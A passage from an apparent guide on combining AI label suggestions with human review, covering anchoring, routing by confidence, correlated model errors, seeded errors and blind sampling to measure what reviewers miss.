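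The study doesn't fully establish whether the extra marks identified real errors. Assisted translators gave lower scores than unaided ones, averaging 76.7 instead of 81.8, possibly because the marks drew their attention to faults. Their scores matched an independent set of expert judgements more closely than the unaided scores, which suggests that many of the marks were useful. However, the detector and the assisted translators both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards systems built on the same model as the detector and suggest using two different models to produce the marks.

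Pre-filled marks also made scores more consistent. The correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53, and between the same translator's scores two months apart from 0.22 to 0.49. Zouhar and colleagues argue that automation bias can't explain this consistency, because people chose the scores themselves. But both translators had just seen the same marks, so anchoring could still explain some of it.

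To check whether translators were paying attention, the researchers damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. In one, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Each translator saw both the damaged and the undamaged version.

| | Working alone | With pre-filled marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Gave the damaged version a lower score | 86% | 76% |

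The first row is some evidence that people keep looking where the detector has marked nothing, but the second row is evidence against this. Unaided translators scored the damaged version lower much more often than they marked the error, so they must often have noticed the error without marking it. Pre-filled marks may have made people more willing to mark the errors they noticed, but no better at noticing them. The planted errors were also absurd, and a subtle mistranslation would be easier to miss.

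Zouhar and colleagues found no sign that translators grew lazier, since they made about as many edits at the end of the job as at the beginning. Translators accepted 84% of the detector's marks in the document just before an obvious planted error, and 73% in the document just after it. Seeing the mistake made them more sceptical, but not necessarily more accurate. The marks in the later document were presumably no worse, so translators were either accepting too many before the error or rejecting too many after it.

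### How much a detector should over-mark

Reviewers don't delete all of the false marks, which weakens the case for over-marking. In the Google experiment on translations, they left 13% to 25% of the planted false marks unchanged.

Suppose a lower threshold makes a detector add 30 marks, 10 right and 20 false. If reviewers keep a fifth of the false marks, 4 remain in the data. The 10 right marks prevent fewer than 10 omissions, because reviewers would have found some of those passages anyway. Rosset's annotators found at least half of the names their detector had missed, and at that rate the lower threshold prevents about 5 omissions. The data then has about 5 fewer omissions and 4 more false marks, and reviewers have to delete the other 16 false marks.

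A hospital should clearly accept that trade, but a team building a dictionary of company names probably shouldn't, since each false entry is as bad as a missing one. The trade also gets worse as the threshold falls, because the detector adds its lowest-confidence marks last, and reviewers who see many false marks may start deleting without reading.

### Before or after the person's own judgement

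The most direct protection against anchoring is to hide the suggestion until the reviewer has answered. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 crowdworkers. Each person saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the ingredients and suggested replacements, sometimes wrongly.

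One group had no AI. Two groups saw its suggestion straight away with an explanation, and one of those also saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The remaining three used what the researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*, which are designs meant to make people think before they accept an answer:

- People chose an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
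- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. The main result covers the three designs together, so it is stronger evidence for making people think in some way than for having them answer first.

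People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also gave the most help to people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. In an annotation team, the reviewers most likely to accept suggestions without thinking may therefore benefit least.

Checking thousands of labels also differs from picking a meal. A 30-second wait is tolerable a few times, but it adds more than eight hours over 1,000 labels.

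Later evidence on forcing people to think is mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two other designs on people who used AI for writing tasks and had to say whether its plans and drafts contained errors. One design focused on assumptions, the other on "what if" questions, and a third group got both. None of the three groups was significantly more accurate than people with no forcing. The only significant difference was that the assumptions design did better than the "what if" design. None of these groups had to commit to an answer first, so the experiment doesn't contradict Buçinca and colleagues on that point, but it shows that adding a prompt to reflect may achieve very little.

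*WhoSaidIt* used the answer-first order to avoid anchoring. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case remained ambiguous, the expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. A pre-filled form, by contrast, in effect favors the model's label. Any team that uses the answer-first order needs a rule for resolving disagreements between the annotator and the model.

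*WhoSaidIt* doesn't report how much time this order adds. (It does report that a job of about two weeks now takes about three hours, but that saving comes from having a model assign the labels instead of people.) A person who answers first has to label everything from scratch and then settle any disagreements with the detector. In the earlier example, labelling from scratch took 6 seconds per label and editing took an average of 3. If the person and the detector disagree on 15% of labels, and each disagreement takes 8 seconds to settle, answering first takes 6 + 0.15 × 8 = 7.2 seconds per label. For 10,000 labels, that is 20 hours, compared with a little over 8 for editing.

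The answer-first order can't be faster than labelling from scratch, so its benefit has to come from better labels. People can still use the detector's output to find things they overlooked, and if the team stores their first answers separately, it can use them to score the detector without the inflation described in the previous section. A team that can't do this for every label could do it only for the debatable categories, where anchoring can affect labels the most.

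### A flag or a replacement

A reviewer can flag a wrong label faster than they can correct it, but a person or a system still has to supply the right one. Requiring reviewers to do this during review also affects their judgement. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the right figure.

Flags work well when the detector can use a rejection to make a better second attempt. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, built a system of this kind for *bounding boxes*, the rectangles that show where an object is in an image. The researchers started with about 3,500 photographs and a list of the objects in each, such as a dog or a bicycle, but no boxes. The system then repeated the same steps:

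1. The detector proposes a box for each listed object.
2. A person presses one key if the box is right and another if it is wrong. A box counts as right if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover together.
3. The detector learns from the accepted boxes.
4. For each rejected box, the system rules out every candidate that overlaps heavily with it, and the detector picks the best of the rest.

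Each check took 1.6 seconds on average. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared this with figures from an earlier crowdsourcing project, where drawing a box took 26 seconds, or 42 with quality control. They also tried asking people what was wrong with a rejected box, for example that it covered only part of the object or included background. This helps the detector narrow its search, but each answer took 2.4 seconds.

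| | Human time | Objects located correctly | Score of the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.8 hours | 83% | 45% |
| Yes, or the type of error | 7.7 hours | 81% | 45% |
| Drawing every box | 33–53 hours | – | 51% |

The last column is mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds objects in new images. The published times imply that reviewers made about 2.9 checks per object with yes-or-no answers and 2.5 with error types. Asking reviewers to name the error saved only about one check in seven but made each check 50% longer, so it increased the total checking time per object.

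Verification saves a lot of time, but the boxes were not good enough for every purpose. About 15% of the "yes" answers were wrong, mostly for borderline boxes, and nearly half of all the mistakes involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the image. These errors did little harm to the detector. A detector trained on boxes drawn in the same 5.8 hours would have scored only 30% to 33%. But one object in six had a misplaced box, which would matter to a team that wanted the boxes themselves, for instance to test other detectors.

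The advantage of verification also depends on drawing being slow. If a better tool let people draw a box in 7 seconds, drawing all the boxes would take about 9 hours, and verification would save only about a third of that time. *Promptable segmentation models*, which outline an object after a person clicks on it or draws a rough box round it, also reduce the advantage. If one more click fixes a bad outline, correcting it takes little longer than flagging it, so the reviewer might as well correct it.

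When someone rejects a label in text, often nothing further happens, as with the mark on "Thomas" in the hospital note. Before building an interface that only lets people flag labels, a team should decide what happens to a flagged label next and who pays for it.

### Approval and silence

In the translation study, any mark that a translator left alone counted as accepted and stayed in the data. This is the fastest arrangement when most suggestions are right, but nobody can tell from the data whether a reviewer checked an unchanged label or never reached it. If a reviewer stops after the first 50 labels in a batch of 100, the detector will appear to have made no mistakes on the other 50.

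The alternative is to make the reviewer approve each label. At half a second per keystroke, this adds about 1.4 hours to 10,000 labels. The team gets a record of what each reviewer was shown and when, but the record doesn't show whether the reviewer thought about the label. Repeated approval could easily become a reflex, and Berzak's reviewers missed many of the parser's errors even though they had to approve every word. None of these studies varied the approval rule alone, so its benefit to accuracy is unknown.

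Approving each mark also doesn't help reviewers find omissions, such as "Ruth" in the hospital note. A sensible compromise for text is to let reviewers leave correct marks alone and have them confirm once, at the end, that they have read the whole text. This takes one keystroke per document and records what the team most needs to know.

### One action for many labels

Many tools let a reviewer relabel a whole group at once, such as every image in a cluster or every occurrence of a word. *Collaborative Learning of Semi-Supervised Clustering and Classification for Labeling Uncurated Data* (2020) describes an interface that sorts images into clusters. The reviewer picks out the images that don't belong and gives the rest one label. This was much faster than labelling the same images without clusters, but the test involved only one user and at most 300 images.

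Editing labels in batches saves effort, but one mistake can affect many labels. In *cVIL* (2024), by Matt, Zeppelzauer and Waldner, 16 people with a computing background labelled photographs by hair colour or by whether the person wore glasses. They used two interfaces, with 2,000 photographs in each. One interface, cVIL, grouped the images by the detector's predicted class and showed how uncertain the detector was about them. The other displayed the images as points in a scatterplot. In both, people could label images one at a time or select a group and label it with one action.

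One participant chose the wrong class for a batch in cVIL, and the accuracy of that person's labels fell sharply. The researchers excluded this participant from the analysis. The other 15 had a median accuracy of 98.4% with cVIL and 96.05% with the scatterplot. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing the interfaces, since the same mistake could have happened in either, but a team deciding whether to allow batch edits at all should include that participant. If someone mislabels a batch of 200 in a set of 2,000, accuracy falls by 10 points, about four times the difference between the two interfaces' medians.

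Labelling in batches also brought little benefit. People labelled an average of 600 images in batches with cVIL, but their final accuracy didn't depend much on how many they labelled this way. The improvement came from the images they labelled one at a time. Matt and colleagues got better results from batches in simulations, partly because the simulated user never included a wrong image in a batch.

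Users of cVIL may not notice that a batch includes images they have never seen, because the preview shows only as many as fit on the panel. It starts with the images the detector is least sure about, which helps users find doubtful cases but hides the detector's confident errors. A random sample would catch some of those. If 10% of a batch is wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one error.

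Matt and colleagues recommend a warning when the class a user chooses doesn't match the group they selected. The interface should also show how many labels are about to change and let the user undo the whole batch in one step. Batch edits are even riskier in text because the same word can need different labels. Someone who removes the name label from every "Parkinson" in a hospital's records will correct the mentions of the disease but also expose the surname of any patient called Parkinson.

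### Confidence and explanations

A confidence figure helps reviewers decide which labels to check more closely, but only if it is accurate. If a detector assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 labels, about 180 of them should be right. A team can check this against a sample of reference labels before showing the figure to reviewers.

*Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, found that showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people struggle to relate how sure they feel to how accurate the AI is.

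The phone-company experiment gives reason not to expect too much from a confidence display. When the detector's first choice was wrong, people accepted it 11% of the time with the weaker detector and 26% of the time with the stronger one. The weaker detector often showed very high confidence in wrong answers, and Desmond and colleagues suspect that this made people distrust it. The stronger one gave more cautious confidence scores and was more often right, so people may have trusted it too much.

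Another explanation for the higher undercorrection with the better detector is that the two detectors made different errors. A better detector gets the easy messages right, so its remaining errors tend to be on messages that would confuse people too. The published figures also imply that people rejected 10% to 12% of correct first choices, with little difference between the detectors.

Explanations have a weaker record. They are supposed to help people spot faulty reasoning, but Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and trusted the AI more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. It also cites evidence that wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." can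 reduce over-reliance on wrong answers, though the effect depends on the phrasing.

Sources may do better because a reader can check them. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) said that checking sources made them more confident in an answer, and that broken links or disreputable sources made them less confident. The equivalent for a label taken from a document is the passage or table cell that the detector used. Showing it would let a reviewer of emissions figures see at once if a number came from the wrong year. However, highlighting text had no significant effect on over-reliance in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where tutors and crowdworkers made judgements about tutoring.

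An explanation also takes time to read. If a two-line explanation adds 5 seconds to each check in the earlier example, editing takes longer than labelling from scratch, even if every suggestion is right. It makes more sense to hide explanations by default and let reviewers click to open one when a label puzzles them.

### The choices compared

| Choice | Likely benefit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
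| Short list beside the item | Helps even if the first choice is often wrong | Slow if the right label isn't on the list |
| Pre-filled answer | Saves entering right labels | Errors stay unless someone acts |
| Over-marking | Fewer omissions | More deletions, and some false marks survive |
| Person answers first | Less anchoring, and unaided labels for scoring | Takes longer than labelling from scratch |
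| Flag only | Very quick | Someone or something else must supply the right label |
| Required replacement | A corrected label, and fewer right ones spoiled | More wrong suggestions accepted |
| Required approval | A record of what the reviewer reached | An extra action, which may become a reflex |
| Batch edits | Many labels for one action | One slip spoils many labels |
| Confidence display | Better-placed trust, if the figures are accurate | Misplaced trust if they aren't |
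| Written explanation | May help with a puzzling label | Reading time, and more trust in wrong suggestions |

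## Choosing which labels people should review

A reviewer who checks every label spends much of their time on labels that were already right. *Routing* reduces this work by accepting the labels a detector is most confident about and sending the rest to people. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls routing the dominant way of combining people and language models in annotation, and cites a 2021 study in which it cut costs by 50% to 96%.

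### What routing saves and what it hides

Suppose a detector assigns 10,000 labels and gets 1,000 wrong. People review the 2,000 labels it is least confident about, which contain 700 of the errors, and the other 8,000 go into the dataset unreviewed. As in the earlier examples, reading a suggestion takes 2 seconds and correcting a wrong one takes another 10. Reviewers accept 30% of the wrong suggestions and change 5% of the right ones to wrong labels.

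| | Review all 10,000 | Review the least confident 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 8.3 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Errors no one sees | 0 | 300 |
| Wrong labels that reviewers accept | 300 | 210 |
| Right labels that reviewers spoil | 450 | 65 |
| Errors left in the dataset | 750 | 575 |

People review 80% fewer labels but spend only 63% less time, because 35% of the labels they review need repair, compared with 10% of all labels.

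Routing also leaves fewer errors than full review here. These reviewers spoil more labels than they fix when fewer than 6.7% of the labels are wrong, and only 3.75% of the 8,000 accepted labels are wrong. If they had checked those labels too, they would have fixed 210 and spoiled 385. But if they spoiled only 1% of right labels, full review would leave fewer errors than routing, 390 compared with 523.

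Either way, 300 errors are now out of reach. Better training or a better interface for the reviewers can't remove them.

### When confidence is poorly calibrated

A detector's confidence is well *calibrated* if it matches how often the detector is right. An overconfident detector can still help a team choose which labels to review. Suppose it reports 99% confidence on labels that are right 90% of the time, and 95% on labels that are right 70% of the time. The less reliable labels still rank lowest, so a team that reviews the bottom 20% will review the same labels as it would with a calibrated detector. But a team that accepts every label above 90% confidence would review none of them.

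Good calibration isn't enough either. A detector that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every label is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't tell anyone where to look. Routing depends on how well the ranking separates right labels from wrong ones:

| Share of errors in the least confident 20% | Review time | Errors no one sees | Errors left in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
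| 70% | 3.1 hours | 300 | 575 |
| 40% | 2.2 hours | 600 | 800 |
| 20% (no better than chance) | 1.7 hours | 800 | 950 |

In the middle row, routing already leaves more errors than the 750 left by full review. Review also gets faster as the ranking gets worse, because reviewers find fewer errors to correct. A team that tracks only hours and corrections could easily mistake this for an improvement in the detector.

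Training a detector on a language model's labels can make the problem worse. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers for hate speech on TikTok trained on human labels with ones trained on language models' labels. With human labels, 2% to 14% of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 90%. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from a GPT model and 21% to 39% with labels from a Qwen model. Classifiers trained on the models' labels had a larger share of high-confidence errors even when they made fewer errors overall, so a cheaper and more accurate detector may still be worse for choosing which labels people should review.

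### Setting the thresholds

A team can test different confidence thresholds on labels it has already checked, rather than take the confidence figures at face value. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok does this for labels that mark problems such as clickbait. TikTok uses the labels to train other models and measure how common each problem is.

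The system accepts the model's label if the predicted probability of a violation is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. A person labels each video in between. If the person and the model agree, the label stands. If not, another person labels the video and the majority decides.

Chen and colleagues looked for the thresholds that let the model label the most videos without overall quality falling below that of people working alone. Human labour fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. The cost of running the model on TikTok's own machines reduced the savings to 25%, 48% and 79%.

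These savings depend on how accurate the human labels were. For sexually suggestive content, those labels had an F1 of only 0.73, so the system could let many errors through and still match them. A team with more accurate annotators would have to set stricter thresholds and would save less.

Doubtful labels can also go to a stronger model before they go to people. Chen and colleagues sent the videos that one model was unsure about to a slower model, which could look up examples and enlarge parts of a frame. The two models together were 78.4% accurate on clickbait, compared with 74.2% for the slower model alone. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) similarly estimates which of an online retailer's items a model can label directly, which would benefit from longer reasoning and which need a person.

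### Asking the model or a verifier

The simplest source of a confidence score is the model itself. *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral dissertation by Beck (2025), reports that using a model's stated uncertainty can lower costs and reduce the need for experts. The evidence comes from *Toward Integrating ChatGPT Into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows* (Beck, Kemeter and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPT-4's image model with human annotators on a land-use task. In a simulation, sending the images with low certainty scores to people cut total costs by more than half with little effect on quality. The simulation doesn't show how people would perform if they received only the doubtful images.

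Another option is a *verifier*, a separate program that estimates whether each label is right. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a language model labelled each text and explained its choice, a verifier scored the label, and people relabelled the texts whose labels scored lowest.

Megagon Labs, the research group behind the study, says the verifier used 150 features: 70 described the text (such as its readability), 7 described the label (such as the probability the model had given it), and 73 described the explanation (such as whether it was sufficient to support the label). The researchers compared the verifier with a common method that uses only the model's probabilities. They looked at the 100, 200 or 300 labels that each method rated least reliable, and the verifier was better at finding wrong labels.

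That result is now mostly of historical interest, because current models make fewer and different errors. Many newer verifiers are language models. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses a second model to criticise the first model's labels, and can use the critic's internal probabilities as the score.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses a language model to check whether logical formulas match the sentences they are meant to translate. The model labels each formula "yes", "no" or "unsure". People review the "unsure" cases first, because these are the least accurate or the most ambiguous, then the "no" cases and finally the "yes" cases. The model also proposes a repair for each "no", but some repairs are wrong and others replace a formula that was already right, so people still have to check them. The paper plots accuracy against the share of items reviewed. A team with such a curve can stop reviewing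 where the curve flattens, which is more sensible than deciding in advance to review 20% of the items.

### Should reviewers see the suggestion?

Wang and colleagues also tested what to show the people who relabel. Some participants saw only the text, some also saw the model's label, and some saw both the label and the model's explanation for it. Participants who had to decide how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, were most accurate when they saw both the label and the explanation. The differences were not statistically significant on the second task, identifying a text's stance.

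The averages combine opposite effects. More assistance made people more accurate when the model was right. When the model was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference.

This matters for routing because a verifier is meant to find wrong labels. Suppose that seeing the suggestion raises people's accuracy by *g* points when it is right and lowers it by *l* points when it is wrong. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, showing them helps as long as *l* is less than nine times *g*. Among the routed labels in the worked example, 35% are wrong, so showing them does harm once *l* is more than about 1.9 times *g*. A better verifier routes a larger share of wrong labels, which weakens the case for showing those labels to reviewers.

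Hiding the AI's labels would also add very little time. Labelling the 2,000 items from scratch, at 6 seconds each, would take 3.3 hours, about 17 minutes more than editing. When labels are wrong this often, working from scratch is probably better, except for labels that take a long time to enter, such as an outline in an image.

### Routed labels are harder than average

The worked example assumes that reviewers do as well on routed labels as on others, which is probably too optimistic. A detector's confidence is often low because a text is ambiguous, an image is blurred or two categories overlap, and these problems make labels harder for people to judge too.

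Suppose someone labelling from scratch is right on 98% of the 8,000 items the detector is sure about and 75% of the 2,000 routed to people. This person would score 93.4% on a random sample of all the items. A team relying on that figure would expect 132 errors in the routed labels, but there would be 500. Routing would still have helped, since the detector got 700 of those items wrong, but the dataset would contain 800 errors instead of the expected 432.

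A team can only find out how well people judge the labels routed to them for review by testing them on such labels. If experts can't agree on the answers, adding reviewers won't help much, and the label definitions probably need work.

### Disagreement between models

If several models label the same items, people can concentrate on those the models label differently. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines disagreement with model confidence, selecting texts where the model is unsure and where the user's labelling rules conflict.

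He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement to find faults in the definitions. Two education experts had spent six months developing a *codebook*, a document that defines each label, for 29 kinds of teaching move in maths tutoring sessions. The researchers took the first version and had six language models from different companies use it to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. They measured the disagreement on each remark as

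disagreement = −Σ p·log₂(p) ÷ log₂(n)

where *n* is the number of models and *p* is the share of them that chose a given label, summed over the labels they chose. The result is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they choose six different labels.

The experts then helped to revise the first codebook in three ways. To test each revised version, the researchers had the six models label 4,032 other remarks, combined the models' answers and compared the result with the experts' labels.

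| What the experts did | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first codebook) | – | 53.4% |
| Edited a model's proposed revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions about disputed cases | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Labelled disputed remarks and explained why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Wrote the final codebook themselves | about 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

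Having experts label disputed remarks without seeing any model's answer worked best, while having them edit a model's proposals achieved almost nothing. The difference isn't necessarily due to anchoring, because the experts also spent three times as long on the labelling, and it led to changes in twice as many codebook entries as they had checked when editing.

The comparison between 3 hours and 300 is also misleading, because the experts did the labelling after the six-month project and the other two exercises, when they already knew the material extremely well. Experts new to the data could hardly have done the same in an afternoon. Still, explaining their decisions on a few dozen disputed cases looks like a very good use of time for people who already know a subject.

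With the study's first codebook, disagreement pointed to the hardest labels, but the models were often wrong about the others too. F1 was 0.30 for the ten labels with the most disagreement and 0.66 for the ten with the least. More than half of the test remarks had one of the ten least disputed labels. If F1 is treated as a rough measure of accuracy, these remarks account for about two fifths of all the errors.

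### Conflicts between a person and a model

A team can also compare a person's label with a model's and send only the conflicts to someone else. TikTok does this for its doubtful videos, and *WhoSaidIt* sent some of its conflicts to a senior expert. Like the answer-first order, this method doesn't save the annotator any time, so it suits projects where ordinary annotators are cheap and experts are scarce.

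*Double Triangle Annotation* has people settle conflicts between two outputs, and argues that this reduces anchoring because they see two competing answers instead of one suggestion to accept or reject. That seems plausible when one of the answers is right. But people may pick the better of two wrong answers, and an error that appears in both outputs creates no conflict for them to settle.

### Errors that never reach a person

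The main weakness of routing is that confident errors and errors shared by several models never reach a reviewer. In the earlier hospital note, a detector could confidently label "Parkinson" as a patient. Omissions are a particular danger. In the translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, skipping the segments in which the detector predicted no error would have saved about 24%, but any errors the detector had missed in those segments would have remained.

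Adding more models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, an average of 87% of them picked the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Chen and colleagues decided against using a second or third model at TikTok because it would often give the same label as the first.

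However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so they could all have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Having people review every question on which the models disagreed would therefore catch nearly all the errors. But people might have to review a large share of the questions, and this method would be much less effective with only two or three models.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes, especially when both models in a pair are accurate. Models built by the same company can be very similar. For example, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement between the two parsers in the MIT grammar experiment did not guarantee quality either.

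### Sampling the accepted labels

The best way to address this weakness is to have people also check a random sample of the labels that routing would not send them. In the worked example, 400 labels drawn at random from the accepted 8,000 would contain about 15 errors. Correcting those 15 hardly improves the dataset, but finding them lets the team estimate that the accepted labels contain about 300 errors and decide whether that is too many. The sample size needed depends on how rare the errors are.

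A very small sample can make labels look more accurate than they are. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) had experts check the 40 items that a model was least confident about and 24 others chosen at random. They confirmed 35 of the 40 and all 24 of the others. But if a tenth of the unreviewed items were wrong, a random sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. Because the experts were confirming the model's answers, anchoring may also have led them to miss some errors.

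TikTok checks its automatically accepted labels at the same rate as its human labels, but an overall sample can still miss a problem that affects one group. The F1 score of TikTok's slower model on sexually suggestive content ranged from 72.4% to 79.1% across the platform's five largest language groups. In the weakest group, the model wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos, against a comparison figure of 8.6%. Chen and colleagues say they need a broader audit before the system accepts more labels automatically. A team in this position should sample each group separately.

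The results of random checks can also help decide which labels people review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that limits the share of the detector's errors that no one reviews. People check every label below a confidence threshold, plus a random share of those above it, such as 5%. When a random check finds an error above the threshold, the threshold rises and people review more labels. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly, and correct labels don't change it.

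An error found by a random check above the threshold represents about 20 errors there, most of which no one has checked, so it moves the threshold much further than an error found below it. If the target is to let 30% of errors go unreviewed, it moves the threshold about 43 times as far.

The method doesn't need calibrated confidence. If the scores are useless, it simply sends more labels to people. On average, the share of errors that escape review differs from the target by no more than

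(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ number of errors

where γ is the random-check rate and η is a setting that controls how far the threshold moves. With both at 0.05 and 1,000 errors, the margin is 4 percentage points, so a team aiming for 30% would get between 26% and 34%. With only 100 errors, the margin is 40 points and the guarantee is worthless. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all labels instead.

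In tests on existing datasets, the share of errors that went unreviewed was usually close to the target. But the method assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. If 30% of the detector's errors go unreviewed and reviewers accept 30% of the rest, 51% will remain in the dataset.

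## Measuring what reviewers miss

A finished dataset doesn't show how many wrong labels its reviewers accepted. A team can find out by planting errors for reviewers to catch, and by having other people label a random sample without seeing the AI's suggestions. The edit log, the tool's record of who changed what, can give an early warning that reviewers are missing errors.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
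|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How often reviewers accept an error like the planted ones | How many real errors there are, or how far suggestions sway debatable labels |
| Blind sample | How far edited labels differ from independent ones, and in which direction | Which labels outside the sample are wrong |
| Edit log | Unusual reviewers and sudden changes | Whether an unchanged label is right |

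Before it sees any results, the team should decide how many errors it can tolerate. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), asks organisations for a test plan that sets out the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance.

### Planting errors

A *seeded error* is a wrong label or an omission that a team plants to see whether reviewers correct it. The ICO suggests a similar exercise called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

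The best seeded errors are mistakes the detector has made. The team takes items that already have settled reference labels, selects those the detector got wrong, and returns them to the queue with the detector's wrong labels. It should also add some items the detector got right, so that the same test measures how often reviewers change correct labels.

To plant an omission, the team deletes a correct mark. Names the detector has missed before, such as nicknames and misspellings, make a fairer test than the date in the hospital note, because the detector found that date easily and a reviewer probably would too.

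Testing reviewers with obvious planted errors makes them look better than they are. Crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed 18% of slips in a number but 69% of figures that broke the rules. If 40% of a detector's real errors were slips and 60% broke the rules, these crowdworkers would miss about 49% of the errors, but an audit that planted only slips would give a miss rate of 18%.

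Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers to test AI systems that review research. The first errors were too basic to reveal the models' limits, so Litvak planted 100 harder ones, some by deleting text. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

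The catch rates are weak evidence of how well people correct labels, because those reviewers were AI systems and a deleted sentence is harder to notice than an unlabelled name still on the page. Litvak also doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A team that plants mistakes its own detector has made largely avoids that problem.

A seed can also be so subtle that it isn't an error. Riley and colleagues called each of their false marks a major fault to be more confident that it was wrong, but this also made the marks easier to spot.

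Seeds should be rare. If a detector is wrong 5% of the time, planting 40 errors among 2,000 labels raises the error rate to 7%, which few reviewers would notice. Planting 40 among 200 raises it to 25%, and reviewers may start checking differently than usual. The translators who edited pre-filled marks became more sceptical after a single absurd error. Reviewers also learn to recognise seeds they have seen before, so the team needs to keep adding new ones. Telling reviewers that seeds exist is fair, and it may make them more careful, which is a benefit if the seeding is permanent.

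Afterwards, the team restores the correct label on every seeded item, whether or not the reviewer caught the error. Riley and colleagues kept their seeded documents out of all their other analyses. Seeds should also stay out of the detector's training data. A hospital should plant them only in copies it will never release, because a seed left in by mistake could expose a patient's name.

### How many seeds a team needs

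If reviewers accept 6 of 40 seeded errors, the measured undercorrection rate is 15%, but with so few seeds the true rate could be much lower or higher. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions in small samples.

| Seeds accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 6 of 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| 30 of 200 | 15% | 11% to 21% |

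With forty seeds, a team can find out whether it has a serious problem, but it can't reliably rank its reviewers. If one reviewer accepts 6 of the 40 and another accepts 12, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The intervals also assume that each seed is an independent test. If one reviewer accounts for most of the accepted seeds, like the translator who kept 78.8% of the false marks, the overall rate in the next batch will depend mostly on whether that person reviews it.

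### A blind sample

Seeded items need a clear right answer, so they can't test reviewers on the debatable labels, where anchoring is strongest. To test those, people who see neither the detector's suggestions nor the edited labels should label a random sample of the items. These people need the same guidelines as the reviewers and at least as much skill. The sample should cover the whole dataset, including labels that no one reviewed and texts in which the detector marked nothing.

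*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a check of this kind on labels of whether the materials for cybersecurity test tasks were consistent. Language models had given 1,400 tasks the same label in two rounds. Pairs of people then labelled 90 of these tasks without seeing the earlier labels or the models' reports, and changed two labels.

Two of the 90 labels checked were wrong, an error rate of 2.2%, but the sample deliberately included more of the tasks that the models had marked as inconsistent. Both errors came from a group of 149 tasks, of which people checked 25. Weighting by group size gives an error rate of (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400.

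The paper warns that 0.85% isn't an upper limit, since groups with no observed errors may still contain some. The other 65 tasks in the sample had no observed errors. If they were a simple random sample of the remaining 1,251 tasks, the error rate among those 1,251 could still be around 5%, or about 60 more wrong labels.

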